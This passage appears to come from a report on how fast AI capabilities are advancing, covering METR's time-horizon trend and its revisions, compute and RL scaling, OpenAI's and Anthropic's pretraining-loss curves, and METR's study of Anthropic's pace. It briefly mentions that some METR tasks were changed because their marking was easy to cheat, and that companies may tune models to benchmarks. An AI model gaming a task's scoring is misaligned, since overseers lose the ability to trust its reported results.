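The curve can also hide uneven results. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. Its 50% horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. The critique also objects that such estimates rested on just 14 tasks.

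### Seven months, then four

Kwa, West and colleagues found in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models, meaning the length of task they can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (which would have meant runaway growth). They also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that this suggestion rested on six data points.

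METR revised the task set in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the marking was easy to cheat. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this made little difference to most results. The table gives the doubling times from both task sets, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

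| Models included | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days (with old estimates for models before 2023) |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The headline doubling time thus fell from seven months to about four, but only part of that change is evidence of acceleration. On the old tasks, starting the trend in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 to 165 days. Switching to the new tasks shortens it further to 131 days, even though the models are mostly the same, so about half of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

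The better evidence is within each column, where the tasks stay the same and later starting dates give shorter doubling times. This partly answers the objection that the 2024 break in the ECI came from a changing mix of benchmarks, because METR gave GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same 228 tasks. The answer is only partial because weak models differ mainly on the short tasks and strong models mainly on the long ones, and the short and long tasks come largely from different collections.

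### When the tasks ran out

A horizon is easiest to measure when the AI succeeds on most of the shorter tasks and fails most of the longer ones. Once the AI succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks available, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data to find the 50% point. Suppose an AI succeeds on 60% of 16-hour tasks and the curve's slope, β, is 0.7. Its 50% horizon is then about 24 hours. If its real success rate is 70% and β is 0.4, the horizon is about 70 hours. A handful of long tasks is too few to tell which estimate is right.

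The published intervals widened accordingly. In January 2026 METR estimated 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. That was narrower than the interval from the old tasks, which had reached 1,268 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of roughly 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the data set had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

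The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest, and the rest had estimated times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, correcting them shrinks every horizon by that factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

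An error in task times that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. One such error would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Their times would then understate how long those tasks take a typical professional, and the real horizon would be growing faster than the published one. Estimated times could have the opposite effect if experts overestimate how long the longest projects take.

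### The November 2026 estimate

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old set. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which multiplies it by ten each year.

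There is no clear sign that the pace picked up again during 2026. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the earlier estimates of seven and four months, but at about 110 days it is inside January's interval of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023 and longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. The comparison is loose because the task sets differ. The estimates fit a single step up in pace better than a self-reinforcing speed-up, as do the recent ECI scores. There is also no sign yet of the slowdown that *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted for 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power.

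In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 would bring it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's own median guess was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By November the record had reached a working week. If that means 40 hours, it was about twice what the old trend implied, and Cotra had given a 20% chance of the record going higher.

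The strength of this evidence depends on the accuracy of the estimated human times. Going from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings, and at 3.6 months each they take about eleven months, which matches the time since Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true human times, but its figures for the shorter tasks were right, the record would be 20 hours and there would have been only two doublings, of 5.4 months each. An error of that size would remove most of the difference from the old trend, and it is hard to rule out without more timings of people on week-long tasks.

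### Some doublings are easier than others

All these doubling times depend on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using results from 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. One of their models replaces log₂ t in METR's formula with f(log₂ t), where f can be any smooth curve that never falls and has the same shape for every AI. A second model also gives each task its own difficulty, which may be higher or lower than expected from its length, and allows for similarities between related tasks.

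To compare the two new models with the straight-line version, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. Both new models were more accurate on all twelve measures, though for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to be sure of. The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes a few minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

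A flat stretch like this can make an AI's horizon grow quickly and then slow sharply, even if its ability rises steadily. Suppose that a task becomes one unit harder each time the human time it takes doubles, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty rises by only one unit over almost four doublings. An AI that gains two units of ability a year would go from 2 to 30 minutes in six months, doubling its horizon about every month and a half. The next four doublings, up to 8 hours, would take two years, or six months each.

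The best models crossed this stretch at about the time of the suspected break. In METR's January figures the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in early 2025. Yet the published figures don't show a burst followed by a slowdown. There were about four doublings between those two models, at five to six months each, and then another 2.4 doublings in the nine months to Opus 4.5, at under four months each. (At the bottom of Opus 4.5's interval, the later doublings would have taken six months each, so this isn't conclusive evidence of a speed-up after early 2025.)

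The distortion is missing because METR fits a straight line, which can't follow the flat stretch. METR rates each AI on its results across all the tasks, most of which lie outside that stretch or straddle it, and then converts the rating into minutes at a constant rate. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each AI's ability, the α of their second model, and rescaled it to compare with METR's horizons. The two series matched almost perfectly, more closely than METR's horizons matched the corrected ones, so METR's plot in effect shows ability on an axis labelled in minutes.

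So the re-analysis leaves the case for acceleration mostly intact. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and the flat stretch can't explain the faster pace since 2023. But they do undermine taking the minutes literally for models with horizons between about 2 and 15 minutes, where some of their estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR had thought it relatively unlikely that allowing a task's difficulty for AI to differ from the time it takes humans would have so large an effect. Reading the plot as a measure of ability also has the same problem as the ECI, because the spacing of the ability scale comes from an assumed logistic function.

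Nguyen and Fithian's result matters more for the newest figures. The old tasks went up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should follow the same straight line for longer ones. If difficulty rises slowly between, say, 20 and 60 hours, a small gain in ability would extend a model's horizon from two days to more than a week. If it rises steeply, a real gain in ability would barely change the horizon.

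### Tasks that need judgment

A program could score every task in METR's earlier sets. The November set adds a few tasks that need human judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results from an article in MIT Technology Review. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

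The models have become better at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best models were "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than usefulness, since none of the designs was useful. We can't tell from two verbal ratings a year apart whether judgment is improving faster than it used to, or more slowly than coding. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

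One would expect this kind of gap if RL, which relies on automatic checks, caused much of the recent speed-up. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts may still disagree. Sayash Kapoor, who expects use of AI to trail well behind its capabilities, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work and welcomed METR's attempt to test it.

METR's earlier work also gives reasons not to apply the software trend to all tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and they did much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored by automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues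 that horizons on AI companies' internal work are far shorter than METR's.

In some fields the horizon is hardly useful as a measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that how long a task takes humans poorly predicted whether an AI would succeed at video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of paid work. In METR's formula, this means β is close to zero. If β were 0.1, the 80% horizon would be about 15,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and neither would help an employer decide which jobs to give to AI.

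The weak results on judgment matter most for the view that AI progress is self-reinforcing, because designing evaluations is part of AI research. As long as people have to do that part, the time it takes limits how much AI can speed up the research overall (Amdahl's law), even if an AI can finish a week of programming on its own.

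## Computing power, training efficiency and pretraining loss

Benchmarks and time horizons measure the results of AI development. If those results have been improving faster since 2024, something about how companies make or run their models should have changed too. The change could be in the amount of computing power ("compute") used for training, how efficiently developers use it, or how much compute the finished models use when they answer.

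### Effective compute

Training compute is the total number of calculations it takes to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute buys. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

E = C × A

Here C is training compute and A is training efficiency relative to a starting date. If a developer uses 4 times as much training compute as it did a year ago, and better methods make training 3 times as efficient, effective compute has grown 12-fold. The new model should be about as good as one trained with last year's methods and 12 times last year's compute.

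When effective compute replaces T in the log-linear formula, S = a + b log T, 12-fold annual growth adds b log 12 to the score each year. With b unchanged, doubling that gain would take growth of 12 × 12, or 144 times a year. If compute still grew fourfold, efficiency would have to improve 36-fold a year instead of threefold. Even the 1.85-fold speed-up in the ECI would require effective compute to grow about 99-fold a year. A modest increase in spending therefore could not have produced the 2024 break. More likely, b rose, or developers began to scale up something they had barely used before.

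Compute and efficiency are also harder to separate than the formula suggests. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example about mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. This design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A company that had known the method for years would then seem to have made an algorithmic advance just by building a bigger model. Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, because AI companies probably measure their efficiency every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time.

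### Which inputs have sped up

The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

| Input | Growth per year | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | One rate for the whole period since 2020 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled |
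| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Down from about 6× in 2023 |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6× | No earlier figure |

Computing power, training efficiency and pretraining loss show no upturn that matches the break in the ECI. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4- to 6-fold a year (90% interval). This is consistent with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar rising 1.49-fold, which together imply 5.2-fold growth. The supply of new chips is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. Over one year, raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Epoch's new index of capacity for running agents rose much faster because it also counts memory and communication between chips. That rise may help explain why agents have become much more widely used, but one year of data can't show whether growth is accelerating.

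Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This money also pays for running models for customers, so it is a poor measure of training.

Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, but that may soon stop. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. If the trend continues, companies will reach that limit around 2027. Unless something else made up the difference, growth in training compute would then slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x.

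Outsiders have less information about efficiency than about any other input, and Epoch AI's dashboard gives no growth rate for it. But there are signs of large gains. The biggest training run Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, so Anthropic built some of the best models of 2026 with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. That gain includes improvements in data and RL as well as algorithms, and Grok 4 may have been inefficient for its time. METR also found that growth in compute does not explain Anthropic's recent speed-up, which makes efficiency the likelier cause.

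### Why the gains from RL might be temporary

A company's total compute can grow at a constant rate while the compute for one use grows much faster. Reinforcement learning (RL) used a tiny share of compute at first, so developers could scale it up very quickly by moving compute from other uses. Suppose total compute grows fivefold every year, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 10 points to a score.

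| | Total compute | RL's share | RL compute | Growth in RL compute | Points gained from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1% | 1 | | |
| Year 1 | 500 | 1% | 5 | 5× | 7 |
| Year 2 | 2,500 | 10% | 250 | 50× | 17 |
| Year 3 | 12,500 | 50% | 6,250 | 25× | 14 |
| Year 4 | 62,500 | 50% | 31,250 | 5× | 7 |

The yearly gain at least doubles for two years, though total compute grows no faster than before. By then RL has half the compute, so its share can't keep multiplying. The gain drops back to 7 points a year, but the company keeps the 17 extra points. Pretraining loses half its compute, which takes away only about 3 points if it has the same return as RL.

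If this is what happened after 2024, the speed-up was a one-time gain and will end. If the time horizon doubled every three and a half months instead of every seven for two years, it would end up about ten times as long as the old trend implied, or two years ahead of that trend, and then return to the old pace. The timing supports this account, because the break came close to the arrival of reasoning models and well before AI could have helped researchers much. As late as mid-2025, Amodei put the help from coding models at perhaps 5%.

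A similar argument applies to the compute a model uses when it answers. A company can let its models write for ten times as long before answering, but it can repeat that increase only a few times before the cost becomes prohibitive. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that such increases explain most of the recent gains, and a reader's comment on it proposes a test. If the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does, progress depends on ever more expensive answers. If it doubles at the same rate, the cost of an AI per hour of equivalent human work stays the same, and there is no obvious reason for the trend to stop.

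The example returns to the old pace because it assumes RL was already adding 7 points a year at the start. If earlier models had gained nothing from RL, the pace would settle at a higher level than before, because pretraining and RL would now each add points every year. The return on RL could also improve as researchers find better practice tasks and better ways to learn from them.

People who think the acceleration is temporary expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but neither the ECI nor METR's time horizons show one yet. RL may still have room to grow, and it is hard to tell how close the limit is because few companies publish how they divide their compute. The gains from RL may also have begun to shrink while something else made up the difference. The obvious candidate is pretraining, on which OpenAI and Anthropic both published data in late 2026.

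### What pretraining loss measures

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do this for each token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

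L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%, the negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.07. Most of that loss comes from the token with a probability of 10%.

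Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for loss as a common measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, and released OpenAI's own figures. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". Taking e^(−L) converts these to typical probabilities for the correct token of 37%, 40% and 47%. The differences look small for models so far apart in ability because the text contains many easy tokens that every model predicts well, so most of the improvement has to come from the hard ones.

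Loss is a useful check on benchmarks because it doesn't share several of their weaknesses. OpenAI measured every model on the same text, so comparing them doesn't require a statistical method to link different tests. The text comes from OpenAI's own codebase and was held out of training, which makes contamination less likely. Scaffolds don't affect the result. As Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss doesn't depend on RL either, and written reasoning doesn't lower it. Loss therefore measures only pretraining and misses everything that RL adds.

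### The bend in OpenAI's figures

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis from 24 November, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data. The data cover 13 models, including an unreleased one that they left out of the fit. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

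That is a far bigger change of pace than in any benchmark index, and it comes almost two years after the break in the ECI. The two measures also differ over the period in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, despite coming out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. The table shows scores for some of its models from that period on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, taken from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

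| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no difference in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

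The table also shows that the 2026 figures are odd. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the ECI score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall in loss of about 0.12 between February and November 2026 should alone have raised the ECI trend by more than 40 points, but it rose by about 10. Two models are too few to establish a reliable rate, though the mismatch is large enough to need explaining.

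METR offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesises that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, meaning a longer answer or chain of reasoning. Loss is measured before any reasoning happens, so it can't reflect these differences, but benchmark scores depend heavily on them. If models rapidly got better at using extra tokens in 2024 and 2025, scores would rise while loss stayed flat. If that improvement then slowed just as pretraining progress sped up, scores could continue on the same trend. In the same way, RL gains could fade without a visible slowdown in the ECI.

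Among open-weight models, the two kinds of progress seem to contribute about equally. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight record (interval 35% to 75%), and the result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to the leading closed models, and OpenAI's figures suggest that the split can change a great deal between periods.

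### A backlog of pretraining gains

The 2026 acceleration may have a more ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated gains in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for a few overlapping runs, each bigger than the last, on compute it had previously been unable to use well. gw isn't certain of this explanation, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

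OpenAI's earliest figures support gw's reading. GPT-4 followed GPT-3.5 within about a year, and the loss fell by 0.08. At the 2026 rate, a fall of that size takes six months. METR's slow rate for 2022 to 2025 therefore averages one large drop with a long plateau, and comparing 2026 with that average makes it look more unusual than it was. A straight line from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model falls by about 0.06 a year and passes through 0.81 at the end of 2025, when OpenAI was still close to 0.9. OpenAI had therefore fallen a year and a half behind this line and then caught up. The calculation shows that the sharp bend is compatible with a steady trend, but it can't prove that one exists, because the end of the line is OpenAI's own position in 2026.

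Measurement problems could also account for part of the bend. GPT-4o used a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same text into 5% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and an equally good model's loss per token rises by about 5%. A real improvement from 0.86 to 0.82 after the change would then look like one from 0.91 to 0.86, so the plateau would begin too high. An uncorrected switch in 2024 could hide progress around then, but it couldn't produce a fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out text. That text is also all code, and a model trained on more code will predict code better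 without improving as much at anything else.

Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help settle the matter. If OpenAI's 2026 models took far more compute than their predecessors and fall on the same curve, the company resumed scaling. If they have much lower loss for the same compute, its methods improved, which would raise the question of whether AI did some of the work. Until OpenAI publishes that graph, the next few models are the best test. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five months at the 2026 rate and a year at the long-run average. The faster rate should continue if AI research assistance is driving it, but will end if it depends on a backlog that runs out. Pachocki expects further gains and thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027.

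### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's data are valuable here because a failure at OpenAI shouldn't affect Anthropic's models. On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve, which goes back to the first Claude model in 2023. The slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, but the loss levels aren't, because each company measures loss on its own code.

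Anthropic, like OpenAI, improved its models for a while without lowering their loss and then made a large advance in pretraining. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140. The curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 describes a steep drop in loss for the November model. This pattern fits an industry that concentrated on RL in 2024 and 2025 and then returned to pretraining better than it fits the idea that one company's mistakes explain everything. However, a single model in November is little evidence of a lasting change in slope.

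The November model scored 186.3 on the AECI, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Readers of *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) disagreed about whether this was unusual. One called it on-trend, because by their calculation the pace from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have led to a score of about 185 by mid-November. Another thought it an extremely dramatic leap, because it was 4.5 points above the September model after only about two months. If the first reader is right, Anthropic's figures present the same puzzle as OpenAI's, in that loss fell sharply while the capability score stayed on trend.

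*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines an earlier jump, Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and quotes Anthropic's explanation. The company interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, done without significant help from the AI models of the time. It conceded that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". More training compute is another likely factor, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining. Human research and larger training runs could therefore account for the jump without a feedback loop. This is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, whose developers had much better AI to work with.

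### Chips and data centres

Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. This is better evidence of how much compute companies will have in a few years than of how fast AI is improving now. Before a company can release a model, it has to order chips, build and power a data centre, and train the model there. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Much of the money spent in 2026 will therefore not affect any model before 2028, and today's models run on hardware that companies ordered when earlier models were the best available.

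The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If Meta finishes it on time, much larger training runs will be possible than today. Whether the resulting models will be correspondingly better depends on how much models improve with more training, which can't be inferred from planned capacity.

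Investors fund this spending because they expect AI to earn it back. They may have good reasons, including private knowledge of unreleased models, but orders and construction would rise in the same way if they were wrong. Spending can also rise because chips or electricity have become more expensive. Much of the new capacity will run existing models for more customers, which reflects adoption rather than better models. Chip shipments at least measure hardware that exists. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones. But one quarter from one supplier doesn't establish a trend, and the computing power of all AI chips sold is still growing 2.5-fold a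 year.

The supply of chips limits how long the leading companies can keep increasing their compute at the current rate. Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding faster than the world's total compute by taking a growing share of it. If a company has 10% of the total and its compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, its share rises by a factor of 1.6 every year and would pass 100% in about five years. Well before then, its growth has to slow to that of chip production, unless production itself speeds up. Epoch AI thinks such a speed-up would take dramatic economic changes, given how much companies are already spending. Once a company's compute growth slows, only better algorithms, better data or a higher return on training could keep capability rising at its present pace.

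## METR's study of the pace of progress at Anthropic

Public data isn't enough to tell whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Companies keep their best models in-house for months, and few publish how efficiently they train or how they divide their computing power. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR study this information internally. METR concluded that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI is probably the main reason. This is the best evidence so far for a self-reinforcing speed-up, but outsiders can check only a small part of it because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication.

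### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from METR that also includes measures of pretraining and RL, the compute used for each, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, so it worked largely from Anthropic's own measurements.

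METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capability and safety research. METR also acknowledges a more general pressure not to criticise a company's redactions, because it could lose access in future.

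### From 15 points a year to 29

METR measured the pace on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic used Epoch AI's software and added its own data, which lets the index score models that Anthropic hasn't released. The index draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data set, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. But few models have scores on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so the link between the two sets of results is weak.

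Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 AECI points a year between March 2024 and October 2025, and have risen by about 29 a year since. METR estimates that the new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, Anthropic's progress in the past year would have taken about two years.

The ratio depends a good deal on the analysis. METR tried other reasonable ways of handling the data and got ratios from 1.1, which is hardly a speed-up, to 2.9. When it included other developers' models, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison and make 1.4 too low.

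The AECI may also stretch recent gains. For models from around the start of 2025, it agrees closely with Epoch's public index, the ECI. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the AECI and 137.6 on the ECI, and o1 scored 142.5 and 142.7. The two indexes seem to diverge for the newest models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the ECI, while its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the AECI. If the scales still agreed, that release would have added 15 points, about a year's progress at the pace measured on the ECI. It seems more likely that the AECI now spreads the strongest models further apart. Anthropic's internal tests may separate these models better than public ones do, or Anthropic may have trained its models on skills that its own tests measure. METR adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores less certain.

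METR bases its overall judgment on more than this index. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but says it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes that judgment to most of the METR staff who worked on the study, so it was apparently not unanimous.

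### The case that AI is the cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It had Anthropic's training compute figures, so it could compare growth before and after October 2025. Under the log-linear formula, compute growing at the same rate as before can't account for the extra 14 points a year, which would have to come from better algorithms, better data or a higher return on training.

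That leaves fewer possible causes but doesn't show that AI was responsible, since people also find better algorithms. Anthropic could have hired more researchers, given them more compute for experiments, or had a run of good ideas. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up as it stood in October 2026, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause.

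Some Anthropic researchers gave explanations other than AI. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, by the count in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), two mentioned hiring; one called it the biggest factor and the other ranked it among the top two. A third researcher's favoured interpretation appears in the published report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". So if AI is behind most of the speed-up, it is mainly by making people faster.

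Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can test whether a bent line fits the published AECI scores, but they can't see some of the evidence behind the 80% figure or behind METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

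Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, because competitors could use estimates of how much its methods have improved, and where. Outsiders would need the same estimates to separate the effect of AI from that of hiring or human discoveries. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to combine it. Even readers who saw everything might therefore disagree about the cause. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and thinks OpenAI and Google have been more open.

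### What Anthropic said in August

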